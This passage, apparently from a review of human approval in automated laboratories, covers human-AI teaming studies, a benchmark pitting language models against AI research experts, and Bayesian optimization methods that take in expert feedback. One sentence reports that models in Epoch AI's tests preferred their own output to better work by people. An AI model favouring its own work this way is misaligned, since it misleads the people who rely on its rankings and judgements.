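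Each method produced 100 experiments. The researchers trained a model on each method's data and measured how often it correctly predicted whether crystals would form. Accuracy was 66.5% before the search and afterward was 66.3% with the chemists' data, 71.8% with the algorithm's and 75.6% with the teams'. On the 989 test experiments, the teams' data led to about 38 more correct predictions than the algorithm's. The crystals needed a night to form, so a chemist could pick the next ten experiments without holding up the robot for long.

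This is the best evidence that a person can improve an algorithm's choices by selecting among them, but there is little of it. Duros and colleagues compared three teams with two runs of the algorithm and two chemists working alone, and the teams' results varied the most. The researchers measured how well the data mapped the chemistry, and a better map does not guarantee more discoveries. One of the chemists working alone explored about as narrowly as random choice did. In the group's earlier contest, *Human versus Robots in the Discovery and Crystallization of Gigantic Polyoxometalates* (2017), the two human experimenters also followed very different strategies. The value of an approval step may depend heavily on which chemist approves the experiments.

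*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, while people and AI did relatively well together at creating content. Combining the two gave better results than either alone when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse.

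The etching game fits this pattern, since the engineer's choices helped early, when they were better than the program's, and hurt later. The Glasgow teams do not fit it, because the algorithm beat the chemists and the teams still beat the algorithm. The design may explain this, since the chemists could only choose among the algorithm's proposals and had to accept half of them, so they could not replace a good plan with a worse one of their own.

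Another explanation is that people and machines make different mistakes. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) presents a method that weights each judgement by how confident the person or model is. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior describes a test of the method in which language models forecast the results of neuroscience studies better than human experts did. Adding a person's judgements to the models' still improved the forecasts, but only when the judgements were weighted by confidence.

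An approve-or-reject button doesn't record how confident the expert is. A chemist who is 55% sure that a proposal is poor overrules the model as completely as one who is 99% sure. Laboratories could ask for a confidence rating and let a low-confidence rejection move the proposal down the list instead of removing it. A later section covers algorithms that use expert advice in this way.

Reviewers also choose differently when they can see the model's uncertainty. *CIME4R* (2024) describes a visualization tool and a test in which chemists took over from the algorithm partway through its search of Shields and colleagues' reaction data. The chemists saw a map of the model's predictions and chose the next five experiments. The map showed that the model's predictions were very uncertain for three ligands, and every chemist chose at least one experiment with one of them. A reviewer who saw only predicted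 yields would have had little reason to do so.

### Language models against experts

The first contest to isolate this skill in current models concerns AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has eight open-ended problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The participant, a person or a model, described each experiment in words and interpreted the results. The same AI coding agent wrote and ran everyone's experiments, so differences in programming skill did not affect the scores. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

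Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each to study the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the benchmark. The strongest model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as this benchmark (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37). If the best expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score, Opus 5.5 would reach it in about 17. Its attempts cost an average of $282, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

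If a reviewer replaced the model's experiments with her own in such a setting, r would be about 0.43, and even an instant decision would not make up for that. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether an expert who reviewed the model's proposals and changed only a few would do better than the model alone.

The lead is also recent. Opus 5.0, an earlier Claude model, was roughly level with the best experts, and the efficiency of leading models on this test has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The contests of 2019 to 2023 compared people with algorithms that started with no knowledge of chemistry or engineering. Language models are trained on the scientific literature, so experts' advantage early in the etching game may already have shrunk.

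The contest offers little support for the common argument that scientists should stay in charge of experiments because of their originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how much they departed from published methods. None contained a component new to the literature. Neither did any of the experts' submissions, of which 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified a component. Forty hours on one processor may be too little for anyone to invent much.

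### From AI research to the wet laboratory

The experts in *TasteVal* were better than the models at deciding whether a result was real. The strongest of them began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Claude model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

This weakness would do more harm in a wet laboratory. Suppose a reaction yields 70% on average, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of three points. If a system tries ten changes that have no effect, the best of the ten results will still average nearly 75%. A system that doesn't repeat that run will plan its next experiments around an improvement that doesn't exist. A chemist might ask for a repeat. A rule that the system must rerun every new best result before building on it could do the same, and would also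 work at night.

The problems also came with a clear score that took under ten minutes to compute and had little noise. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though the drop could be due to chance with so few problems. The experts did not attempt these harder versions and might have slowed down too. The original contest is a fair guide for a laboratory that measures one yield with a reliable instrument, but a poorer one where researchers still have to work out what to measure, as they often do in biology.

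Other differences are physical. A computing experiment does not leak, run out of reagent or injure anybody, and a model choosing training data has no equivalent of the failing spectrometer lamp. The contest therefore provides evidence about the reviewer's value in choosing experiments, but little about her value in catching hazards and faults.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on work that has no simple score. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the group's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. In a second round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 did best, averaging 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra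 averaged 65%. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

This is desk research, but a laboratory needs some of the same skills. In the Chalmers yeast study, a wrong prediction led to one of the most interesting results, lysine's protection against concentrated sugar. A model that struggles to pick out key findings could easily miss such a result. A model's preference for its own work matters wherever a laboratory lets the model rank staff ideas alongside its own.

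On this evidence, models are strongest at choosing the next experiment towards a measurable goal, which is the decision people retain when they must approve every experiment. Models are weaker at deciding which goals are worth pursuing and which results deserve attention. A scientist with an hour a day for oversight would probably use it better reviewing results than approving proposals, provided that something else checks the proposals for safety.

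### Drug candidates

In drug discovery, scientists routinely pick from lists that a model has ranked, but nobody has shown how much their picks improve on the model's ranking. In the leukaemia study described earlier, three of the oncologists' five picks from Co-Scientist's top thirty worked in cell tests. Robin, built by the non-profit FutureHouse, worked on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. It proposed helping certain retinal cells clear away waste and ranked drugs that might do so. Researchers tested some of them in cultured cells. Robin analyzed the results and proposed more candidates, including ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, which worked best.

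Neither project had a control arm in which the laboratory tested the system's top choices without human selection. Both aimed to show that a system could produce hypotheses worth testing, and a few successes are enough for that. Measuring what the scientists added would have required a second set of drugs and more laboratory work, and the developers were not trying to measure it.

Five drugs from each set would also have been too few to show whether the oncologists chose better than Co-Scientist. Even if the laboratory had tested Co-Scientist's own top five and only one had worked, compared with three of the oncologists' five, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about half the time between equally good sets. Testing all thirty drugs would have been more informative, because every possible choice of five could then be scored against the results.

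*The Chemical Imitation Game* (2026) lists some of the questions medicinal chemists consider besides whether a drug will work in a dish: whether the compound is affordable to make, how the body will break it down, whether its mechanism makes sense for the disease, and whether it is new enough to patent. Only some of this knowledge helps a compound do well in a cell test, so the test could understate the chemists' contribution. Software can also estimate several of these properties, and the essay notes that newer systems combine such predictions with the model's proposals.

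Neither side of the argument can use the claims about scientists' judgement in a 2024 paper that seemed to provide the missing evidence. In it, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, reported on an AI tool in a large company's materials laboratory and claimed that the scientists who were best at judging the tool's suggestions gained far more from it than the others. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the source, reliability or validity of the data, or in the truth of the research.

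### Testing the approval step itself

A laboratory can get part of the answer from its own records, by counting how many proposals its reviewers reject. Suppose a reviewer only accepts or rejects, and the next proposal is ready whenever she rejects one. If she rejects a share s of the proposals, and every one of them would have been useless, the share of useful experiments rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). By the earlier formula, approval then speeds up discovery only if

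s > L/(L + E)

To speed up a loop with a one-hour wait and a one-hour run, a reviewer has to reject more than half of all proposals and never reject a good one. In the earlier office-hours example, where a 20-hour run waits 13.6 hours on average, she has to reject more than 40%. With a two-hour wait and a three-day run, 3% is enough. A reviewer who rejects one proposal in twenty can't speed up a fast loop, however good her judgement. She can beat this limit only by improving proposals or adding her own.

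Measuring how good the experts' rejections are requires an experiment, which could be run without new chemistry. Researchers could reuse the 1,728 measured yields from the reaction game and give every campaign the same starting data and a modern model. In one arm, the model would run alone. In a second, a chemist would set limits at the start and then not intervene. In a third, a chemist would accept, change or reject each proposal. Researchers would record how long the chemist took so that they could calculate the results for any execution time. With fifty players, they could also measure how much reviewers differ.

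A replay cannot include contamination, hazards or a reagent that nobody thought to list, so the same three arms would also have to run in a working laboratory, on many different problems assigned at random. The staff who confirm the results should not know which arm produced each sample.

The number of experiments needed depends on how much a reviewer helps. By the usual statistical standards, a laboratory would need about 80 experiments in each arm to detect an improvement from 20% useful experiments to 40%, and about 290 in each arm to detect an improvement from 20% to 30%. A robot that makes a thin film every 50 minutes could run the larger trial in about three weeks. In drug discovery, at around $1,000 per custom compound, synthesis alone would cost almost $600,000.

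## How expert judgement is built into Bayesian optimization

A chemist who rejects a proposed experiment often knows something that isn't in the surrogate model's data. The basic optimization loop doesn't use that knowledge, because the model is trained only on measured results, so its next proposal may be much the same as the one she rejected. Researchers have designed versions of Bayesian optimization that use an expert's judgement as a second source of data. Some collect it once, before the search begins, while others wait for the expert's answer before every experiment.

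A short calculation shows what those stops have to earn. Suppose a search needs n₀ experiments without advice and n₁ with it, and the loop stops for q answers along the way. With decision latency L and execution time E, the search takes n₀E without advice and n₁E + qL with it. Advice saves time when

(n₀ − n₁)/q > L/E

Each answer therefore has to save more than L/E experiments on average. If an answer takes an hour and an experiment takes a day, saving one experiment makes up for the time spent on up to 24 answers. If an experiment takes ten minutes, each hour-long answer has to save more than six experiments.

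### Beliefs stated before the search

The cheapest way to use an expert is to question her once, while the laboratory is still preparing. Hvarfner, Stoll and colleagues (2022), in *πBO*, have her state how likely she thinks each possible setting is to be the best one. The method multiplies the acquisition score by this belief, π, raised to a power that shrinks as results arrive:

weighted score = score × π^(β/n)

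Here n is the position of the experiment in the sequence, and β sets how long the expert's belief influences the search. Hvarfner and colleagues set β to a tenth of the planned number of experiments.

They mostly use expected improvement as the score, which is the average number of points by which a result would beat the best one so far, counting any worse result as zero. In the temperature example from the first section, if the best yield so far is 74%, the expected improvement is 1.20 points at 80 °C and 1.81 points at 100 °C, so the ordinary method picks 100 °C. Suppose the chemist thinks 80 °C is four times as likely as 100 °C to be the best temperature and plans 50 runs, so β is 5.

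| Experiment | Exponent β/n | Weight of her belief in favour of 80 °C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1,024 | 80 °C |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 80 °C |
| 10 | 0.5 | 2 | 80 °C |
| 20 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 100 °C |
| 50 | 0.1 | 1.15 | 100 °C |

At the 17th experiment, her belief multiplies the score of 80 °C by only 1.50. This raises it to 1.80, just below the 1.81 for 100 °C, so the choice switches to 100 °C. The table holds the model's predictions fixed to isolate the effect of the exponent. In a real search, each run at 80 °C would reduce the uncertainty there, and the switch would come sooner.

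Hvarfner and colleagues prove that a wrong belief does no lasting harm. After n experiments, the worst-case loss, meaning the gap between the best result found and the best possible one, is at most (π_max/π_min)^(β/n) times that of ordinary expected improvement. Here π_max and π_min are the highest and lowest beliefs in the search space, and β sets how much weight the beliefs get. With β = 5 and a ratio of 4, this factor is 1.15 at the 50th experiment. A very confident expert might rate her favourite setting a million times as likely to be best as the least likely one. The factor is then 4 at the 50th experiment and a million at the fifth, so the proof offers almost no protection in a short campaign.

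The proof assumes that the result varies smoothly with the settings and that the expert's belief is above zero everywhere. A belief of zero would permanently exclude a setting, since zero raised to any positive power is still zero. The approved range in an earlier example had the same effect, because it ended at 90 °C when the best yield was at 105 °C.

In tests, well-placed beliefs kept the search up to ten times closer to the best value than an ordinary search that started at the expert's favourite setting. When the belief was centred on the worst region, the method recovered to perform about as well as the ordinary search. In one test, tuning an image classifier, it did better after four trials than the ordinary method did after 50. Hvarfner and colleagues call this a 12.5-fold speedup in time, although the figure is the ratio of 50 trials to four. The belief in that test came from publicly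 available default settings.

An expert may find it hard to assign a probability to every combination of ten variables, and she cannot revise her belief once the search has begun. *Dynamic Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) introduces DynaBO, which accepts new beliefs at any point in a search, gives each one less weight as it ages, and includes a safeguard against misleading ones. DynaBO was designed for tuning machine-learning models, but in many laboratories, too, the person in charge learns as results come in. A chemist surprised by the 30th result could enter a new belief then.

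### Comparisons that arrive at any time

Feedback is blocking if the loop waits for it, and non-blocking if the loop continues without it and uses it when it arrives. In *How Useful is Intermittent, Asynchronous Expert Feedback for Bayesian Optimization?* (2024), Kristiadi, Strieth-Kalthoff and colleagues ran the optimization and the expert's feedback as two separate computing threads. The first thread chooses and runs experiments without stopping. The second shows the expert pairs of settings from the existing data, records which of each pair she prefers, and fits a preference model to her answers.

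The preference model gives each setting a rating r. If two settings have ratings r₁ and r₂, the model predicts that she will prefer the first with probability

e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

A lead of one point means that the expert will prefer the higher-rated setting 73% of the time. Elo ratings use the same formula with a different scale.

Whenever the first thread needs a new experiment, it draws one plausible yield curve f from the surrogate model and one plausible set of ratings r from the latest preference model. It then runs the setting with the highest value of

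f + γr

where γ (gamma) sets how much the expert's preferences count. Suppose that, after rescaling, the drawn yield curve gives 0.4 at 80 °C and 0.9 at 100 °C, and the ratings are 0.8 and −0.2. With γ at 1, the scores are 1.2 and 0.7, and the method runs 80 °C. With γ at 0.25 they are 0.6 and 0.85, and it runs 100 °C. The choice changes at 0.5.

Kristiadi and colleagues simulated an expert who gave three comparisons at a randomly chosen 10% of steps, fewer than 100 in all. These comparisons were enough to clearly improve the search on four mathematical test functions when the surrogate model was a Gaussian process. They also helped on three drug-discovery datasets, where the goal was to find molecules with good docking scores (computer estimates of how well a molecule fits a target protein).

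The feedback made the search worse on one of the test functions when the surrogate was a neural network. The researchers think this happened because they kept γ at 1, and they recommend lowering it as measurements accumulate. In another test, the simulated expert preferred settings far from the best one, and the search moved towards them, and moved further when feedback was more frequent. A chemist might want this if she prefers molecules that are easy to make. But the method cannot distinguish such a preference from a mistake, and it comes with no proof that bad advice does no lasting harm.

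With non-blocking feedback, the one-hour robot from an earlier section would no longer lose 123 hours a week to delay. Feedback at 10% of its 168 possible weekly runs would mean about 17 short sessions and 50 comparisons, which could fit into office hours. The simulated feedback, however, arrived at random throughout the search. A nine-to-five reviewer would give the robot no new advice from Friday evening to Monday morning, and nobody has shown that advice works as well in bursts.

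The expert also cannot veto an experiment with this method, since a low rating only makes it less likely. Non-blocking feedback therefore suits a laboratory that wants to use a chemist's knowledge of where good results lie, but the laboratory needs separate rules for hazards.

### Accept or reject

*Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts* (Xu, Adachi et al., 2024) presents the closest formal model of the approval step. Its algorithm, COBOL, proposes one experiment at a time, which the expert accepts or rejects. From these answers, the algorithm estimates the expert's reluctance g about each setting. The expert rejects a setting with probability 1/(1 + e^−g), so a reluctance of 0 means a 50% chance of rejection, 3 means 95% and −3 means 5%.

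Each round goes as follows, restated for a search that maximizes yield:

1. The algorithm finds the ordinary candidate, the setting with the highest upper confidence bound.
2. It finds an expert-informed candidate by subtracting from each setting's bound a multiple, λ, of the lowest reluctance consistent with the expert's past answers. The multiple rises when the candidate looks likely to be rejected even on that estimate, and otherwise falls.
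3. It checks that the expert-informed candidate could plausibly be the best setting, and that the ordinary candidate's uncertainty is no more than η (eta) times as large. If either check fails, it runs the ordinary candidate without asking the expert.
4. If both checks succeed and her past answers already predict her reply closely enough, it runs the expert-informed candidate without asking.
5. Otherwise it asks her. If she accepts, it runs the experiment. If she rejects, it records her answer and begins again at step 1.

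In the temperature example, the ordinary candidate is 100 °C, with a predicted yield of 66% and an uncertainty of 12 points. Suppose the chemist's answers favour 80 °C, where the uncertainty is 3 points. Xu and colleagues set η to 3 by default, so the algorithm considers 80 °C only if the uncertainty at 100 °C is at most 9 points. Because it is 12, the algorithm runs 100 °C without asking her. If it were 8, she would see the proposal for 80 °C, unless her past answers had already made asking unnecessary.

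COBOL can therefore run an experiment that the chemist would have rejected. Xu and colleagues say they do not treat the expert's belief as a constraint, because experts can be wrong. This is sensible if the only aim is the best yield, but a laboratory that requires approval for safety would need another way to block hazardous settings.

### The two guarantees

Xu and colleagues prove what they call a no-harm guarantee, which holds even if the expert deliberately gives bad advice. The total shortfall, which is the sum of how far each experiment falls short of the best possible result, grows no faster than it would without the expert, except that the bound is larger by a constant factor of up to (2 + η)/4, or 1.25 at the default setting. If the total grows roughly as the square root of the number of experiments, for example, the average shortfall per experiment halves between the 25th and the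 100th, and bad advice can slow this decline but not stop it.

The handover guarantee limits how often the expert has to answer. At first she may have to answer several times for each experiment. As her answers accumulate, the algorithm predicts them better, and Xu and colleagues prove that the number of answers grows more slowly than the number of proposals. The share of proposals she has to judge therefore tends to zero.

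This proof concerns the very long run. For a search over four variables with the type of smooth model used in the tests, the bound on the number of answers grows as the 15th power of the logarithm of the number of proposals. If the bound's unstated constant is one, the bound falls below the number of proposals only after about 10²⁷ proposals. For a campaign of 50 runs, the better evidence is that the number of questions leveled off in simulations.

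Both guarantees depend on the same assumptions. The yield and the expert's reluctance must each vary smoothly over a bounded search space. Measurement errors must be independent and average zero, which isn't true of a spectrometer whose failing lamp makes every reading too high. The expert's beliefs must stay fixed, although a chemist learns from every result. Xu and colleagues tried dropping her older answers to allow for this and found no significant gain. The algorithm handles only one proposal at a time, though they think extending it to batches would be easy.

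Neither guarantee ensures that good advice speeds up the search. Xu and colleagues argue that an algorithm cannot both fully exploit good advice and be fully protected against bad advice, because the quality of the advice is unknown at the start. *In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback* (2026) also treats the expert as a source "whose usefulness cannot be taken for granted".

In tests of COBOL on battery electrolytes, four researchers with postdoctoral-level knowledge of lithium-ion batteries gave advice on four design problems. COBOL outperformed all the other methods tested on a standard electrolyte and a variant with one different solvent. On two new classes of material, the researchers' choices were worse than random ones. Methods that put more trust in experts performed poorly on these, while COBOL did about as well as ordinary optimization.

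Because experts were scarce, Xu and colleagues asked each one to label 50 random settings per problem beforehand, fitted a model to the labels, and used its predictions in place of the expert's answers. The search ran on a laptop, and no researcher judged its proposals as it ran. The study tested what battery experts believe about electrolytes, but not how they react to a specific proposal when they can see results.

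The tutorial by Yu and colleagues suggests a simpler rule, which is to ask the expert only when the model is very uncertain or several candidates score almost equally. With κ at 0.9 in the temperature example, 80 °C and 100 °C score 76.7 and 76.8, so the chemist's opinion can decide between them without overruling the model. COBOL instead asks the expert when her answer is hard to predict. The tutorial's rule has no proof behind it, but a laboratory could add it to an existing loop in an afternoon.

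### A choice before every experiment

The methods that wait most for the expert need her answer before each run. *Looping in the Human* (Adachi, Planden and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, CoExBO, which first shows the expert 100 random pairs of settings and asks which of each pair looks better. It then proposes two experiments per round, one from ordinary optimization and one that takes account of her preferences, and she picks which to run.

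To find the second candidate, CoExBO turns her preferences into a predicted yield with its own uncertainty and averages it with the surrogate model's prediction. The weight on her prediction is

w = σ² / (σ² + s² + γt²σ²)

where σ is the model's uncertainty, s is the uncertainty of her prediction, and t is the number of the round. Adachi and colleagues set γ to 0.01. Suppose the model predicts a yield of 66% at 100 °C with an uncertainty of 12 points, and her comparisons imply 80% with an uncertainty of 6.

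| Round | Weight on the expert | Combined prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 77.1% |
| 10 | 44% | 72.2% |
| 30 | 10% | 67.4% |
| 50 | 4% | 66.5% |

If the expert's comparisons were so inconsistent that her prediction was uncertain by 36 points, it would get a weight of only 10% in the first round. πBO makes no such adjustment and relies on even a vague belief as heavily as the expert's stated probabilities imply.

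CoExBO also has a no-harm result, but it holds only in the limit. As rounds accumulate, the combined score approaches the ordinary one, and the ratio of the two shortfalls approaches one. The proof assumes that the surrogate model's confidence ranges contain the true values, and it guarantees little for the first ten rounds, when the expert's weight is largest.

Reducing the expert's weight over time fits the reaction game described earlier, in which the chemists started better and the algorithm then overtook them. By round 15, CoExBO would give an expert at most 31% of the weight. But a fixed schedule would give the same early weight to an equally confident chemist working on a new class of material that she understands poorly.

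Four battery researchers tried CoExBO on two electrolyte problems, and it found good mixtures in fewer trials than eight rival methods. It did even better when it explained its proposals with Shapley values, which split a score among the variables by how much each contributes. One participant relied heavily on the algorithm's suggestions at first, while another kept trusting their own preferences even after the model had improved.

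The two candidates become more alike as the expert's weight decreases, so her choice matters less with each round, but the loop still waits for it. A laboratory could stop asking her once the candidates are nearly the same and lose almost nothing.

### A short list of different options

Savage and del Rio Chanona (2024), in *Human-Algorithm Collaborative Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems*, give the expert more options to choose from. One is always the option the ordinary method would choose. The algorithm selects the others to have high scores and to differ from one another, so that the expert doesn't have to choose between near-identical options such as 80 °C and 81 °C.

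It measures how much the options differ with the determinant of their covariance matrix, which is larger when the surrogate model predicts that the options will behave independently. For two options with correlation ρ, the determinant is 1 − ρ². Temperatures of 80 °C and 81 °C might have a correlation of 0.99, which gives 0.02, while 80 °C and 100 °C might have a correlation of 0.5, which gives 0.75. The algorithm finds the lists for which neither the total score nor the variety can improve without the other getting worse. It then picks the list at the bend in the trade-off curve between score and variety, beyond which adding variety lowers the score much more.

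Savage and del Rio Chanona then simulated experts of different quality. On problems with two variables and no measurement noise, the expert had to pick the best of four options 75% of the time to beat ordinary optimization. With noise equal to 5% of the range of results, an expert who picked at random did as well as ordinary optimization, and with 10% noise random picking did better. Random picks help because they make the search explore more. In noisy problems, some of the benefit of human choice may therefore come from this added variety, which a laboratory could get from a random number generator without waiting for a person to choose.

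Six chemical engineering postgraduates also used the method for 32 rounds on two simulated problems, designing a coiled reactor and feeding a culture of cyanobacteria that make a blue pigment. On average they did better than ordinary optimization, though their lead shrank over time in the reactor problem. They had also been allowed to choose up to eight starting experiments, which accounted for much of the improvement in the cyanobacteria problem. The students began with sensible patterns such as constant light, while the ordinary method began with random ones. Advice given once, before the start, would have produced that part of the improvement.

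The students' comments show a flaw in asking people only to choose. One wanted to say that none of the options was any good. Another picked an option they expected to fail, explaining, "I'll select it to stop it getting recommended". This wastes a second in a simulation, but could waste a week of work and a batch of material in a laboratory. A reject button would prevent it, but Savage and del Rio Chanona left one out because rejections could bias the search and rule out the best setting by mistake. COBOL's checks address that problem.

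### Fusion and cell culture in 2026

*Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications* (Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues, May 2026) is a successor to CoExBO applied to inertial fusion, in which lasers compress a fuel pellet. The energy released depends heavily on the shape of the laser pulse, and facilities fire at most about ten shots a day, on a few days a year. The method replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network trained beforehand on related simulations, so the search starts with some knowledge of how pulses behave.

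They also reduced the expert's work. Experts in complex fields had resisted labelling many random pairs, so the method draws pairs only from ranges that the experts consider promising. Two physicists labelled 100 pairs in about an hour. During the search, two experts chose between two proposals in each round, and the computer took about 20 seconds to prepare each pair with its explanations.

The search reached the best pulse in four simulated shots, compared with nine for the rival methods. To imitate the gap between simulation and reality, the researchers trained the network on one version of the physics and tested it on another. On the other problems, including molecule design and superconductors, the experts were simulated too.

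The physicists' advice explains only part of the improvement. When the researchers replaced the promising range with the worst possible one, the method still outperformed CoExBO, which has no comparable pre-trained network, and on most tasks it matched another method that uses pre-training but no expert. A laboratory with good simulations might therefore get much of the gain without consulting experts, though accurate advice improved the results further in these tests.

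The second development is in drug manufacture, where cells in a tank produce a protein over two weeks. *A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development* (Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that shows the expert a set of recipes, each the best for some balance of predicted output, uncertainty, expected purity and robustness to small errors. She sets minimum values, which remove most of the recipes, and picks a batch from the rest.

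The minimum for purity applies to the probability of meeting a target, such as a purity above 80%. A recipe with a predicted purity of 84% and an uncertainty of 4 points has an 84% chance of meeting that target. A recipe with a predicted purity of 86% and an uncertainty of 10 points has a 73% chance. If the expert requires a chance of at least 80%, only the first recipe qualifies, despite its lower predicted purity.

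In the worked example, the expert first required a 60% chance and chose five recipes. After six rounds she raised the requirement to 90% and ran the only three recipes that met all her conditions. In this approach, the expert approves both the limits and the batches, and tightens the limits as knowledge improves.

The cell culture was simulated, and the performance tests used four simulated experts, each following a fixed rule. The best of them picked the recipe with the highest true output, which it knew because the researchers had given it the true values. Stricker and colleagues state that they did not design the method to outperform ordinary optimization. Its value is in showing a person the trade-offs, and measuring that would require a study with real process engineers. Delay is a minor concern here, as it was for the two-week synthesis in an earlier section.

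### Who the experts were

The table sets out how often each method stops and whose judgement it used in tests.

| Method | When the loop waits | Source of the judgement | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief stated in advance | Before the start | Default settings and beliefs written by researchers | Test functions, tuning of machine-learning models |
| Comparisons at any time | Never | Simulated experts | Test functions, docking scores |
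| Accept or reject | Often at first, then less | Simulated experts, models of four battery researchers | Test functions, electrolytes |
| Choice of two | Every experiment | Simulated experts, four battery researchers | Test functions, electrolytes |
| Short list | Every experiment | Simulated experts, six postgraduates | Test functions, two simulated processes |
| Choice of two, for fusion | Every experiment | Two physicists at a time, simulated experts elsewhere | Simulated laser shots and existing datasets |
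| Minimum values and batches | Every batch | Four invented experts | Simulated cell culture |

None of these tests involved a physical experiment. About a dozen people took part, and all of them worked on problems that a computer could score immediately.

Tests with simulated experts probably overstate the benefit of good advice. For the test functions, Kristiadi and colleagues' expert always preferred the setting nearer to the true best one, which no chemist could do. CoExBO's simulated expert made mistakes, but mostly from random noise. Real mistakes often come from habits, such as the preference for familiar ligands mentioned earlier. Training a preference model on more answers from a chemist with such a habit will increase the model's confidence in her mistaken preference. Some researchers tested experts who were consistently wrong, which is the harder case, but an expert who is right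 about temperature and wrong about ligands is more typical than one who is always right or always wrong.

The docking test came closest to realistic preferences. Its simulated expert was a model trained on the choices of 35 medicinal chemists. But their preferences were about what makes a good drug molecule in general and were unrelated to the three target proteins.

### Counting hours as well as experiments

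The main comparisons in this research plot progress against the number of experiments or rounds, which leaves out the time experts take to respond. This matters little for the battery work. Xu and colleagues report that an expert takes from a few seconds to several minutes to answer, while making and testing a cell takes at least a week. Even a reviewer who took a day to respond would lengthen the cycle by at most one seventh.

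In the students' reactor problem, by contrast, Savage and del Rio Chanona say one simulation takes about an hour, although they used a fast approximation for the trial. Suppose instead that each run took the full hour and an engineer working nine to five had to choose before each one, starting on a Monday morning. She could start nine runs a day and would finish the 32nd at two o'clock on Thursday afternoon, 77 hours after she began. An unattended computer would have finished 77 runs by then. A fair comparison would therefore set her result after 32 runs against the ordinary method's result after 77, but the published curves compare both after 32.

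The approach in the fusion result can still save time after the experts' time is counted, if each experiment is slow enough. A robot that makes a thin film every 50 minutes would take seven and a half hours to do nine unattended runs. If expert input again cut the number of runs from nine to four, those four runs plus an hour of labelling would take four hours and 20 minutes, leaving about 48 minutes for each of the four decisions. An expert at her desk could easily decide in that time, but one who had gone home could not. For a simulation that takes 80 seconds, nine unattended runs would finish in 12 minutes, before the physicists had labelled a quarter of the pairs.

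Researchers could correct the omission with little extra work by reporting how many answers the expert gave and how many experiments the search took. Any laboratory could then combine these counts with its own decision latency and execution time. COBOL's developers already count both, so their method is the easiest to judge this way.

Laboratories could also keep equipment running while a proposal waits for a chemist's decision. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes a search for organic laser materials in which experiments finished at different times. Before ranking new candidates, the software filled in plausible results, drawn from the surrogate model, for the experiments still in progress. Software could treat a proposal awaiting approval the same way while the robot runs the next candidate. This use is untested, and according to the review, even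 the original technique is less common in materials laboratories than batches whose experiments all start and finish together.

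## Approving single experiments, batches or whole campaigns

A chemist can shorten the time a loop spends waiting by deciding less often. If she approves eight experiments at once, the loop waits for her once instead of eight times. In exchange, the algorithm has to choose all eight before it has any of their results, so it usually needs more experiments to reach the same goal. For a laboratory that can run a whole batch in parallel,

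total time = number of rounds × (execution time + decision latency)

where the number of rounds is the number of experiments needed divided by the batch size.

Suppose a search needs 40 experiments when the laboratory runs them one at a time, and each takes 10 hours to run after a 14-hour wait for approval. The search takes 960 hours, or 400 hours without approval. Suppose the same search needs 64 experiments when they are approved and run in parallel batches of eight. It then takes eight rounds of 24 hours, or 192 hours, which is less than half the time that single experiments take without approval. Even if batching raised the number of experiments to 128, the search would take 16 rounds, or 384 hours, still slightly less than 400.

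This comparison is a little unfair because the unattended laboratory could also run batches of eight, and would then finish in 80 hours. Batching reduces the total wait from 560 hours to 112.

Much of the saving also comes from equipment that runs experiments in parallel. A robot that handles one experiment at a time takes 80 hours to run a batch of eight. The table extends the example to both kinds of laboratory, using invented figures for the number of experiments needed.

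| Batch size | Experiments needed | Rounds | Hours, batch run in parallel | Hours, batch run one by one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 960 | 960 |
| 2 | 44 | 22 | 528 | 748 |
| 4 | 52 | 13 | 312 | 702 |
| 8 | 64 | 8 | 192 | 752 |
| 16 | 96 | 6 | 144 | 1,044 |

With parallel equipment, going from batches of eight to batches of 16 saves 48 hours but requires 32 more experiments. That is worthwhile if an experiment uses a drop of solution, but not if it uses a $1,000 custom compound. With a single robot, the best batch size is four, and batches of 16 are slower than approving every experiment separately. *Performance Analysis of Sequential Experimental Design for Calibration in Parallel Computing Environments* (2024) reports a similar pattern in computer simulations, where the time software takes to choose the next runs corresponds to decision latency. The best batch size was smaller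 when runs took longer relative to the time needed to choose them.

With a single robot, however, the chemist can approve a list of 40 acceptable settings at five o'clock, and the algorithm can pick from it through the night, using each result to choose the next setting. The robot with one-hour runs, which stood idle on nights and weekends in the office-hours example, would then keep working. The agent in Toronto chose from its 28 approved samples in the same way. In both cases, the best option may not be on the list.

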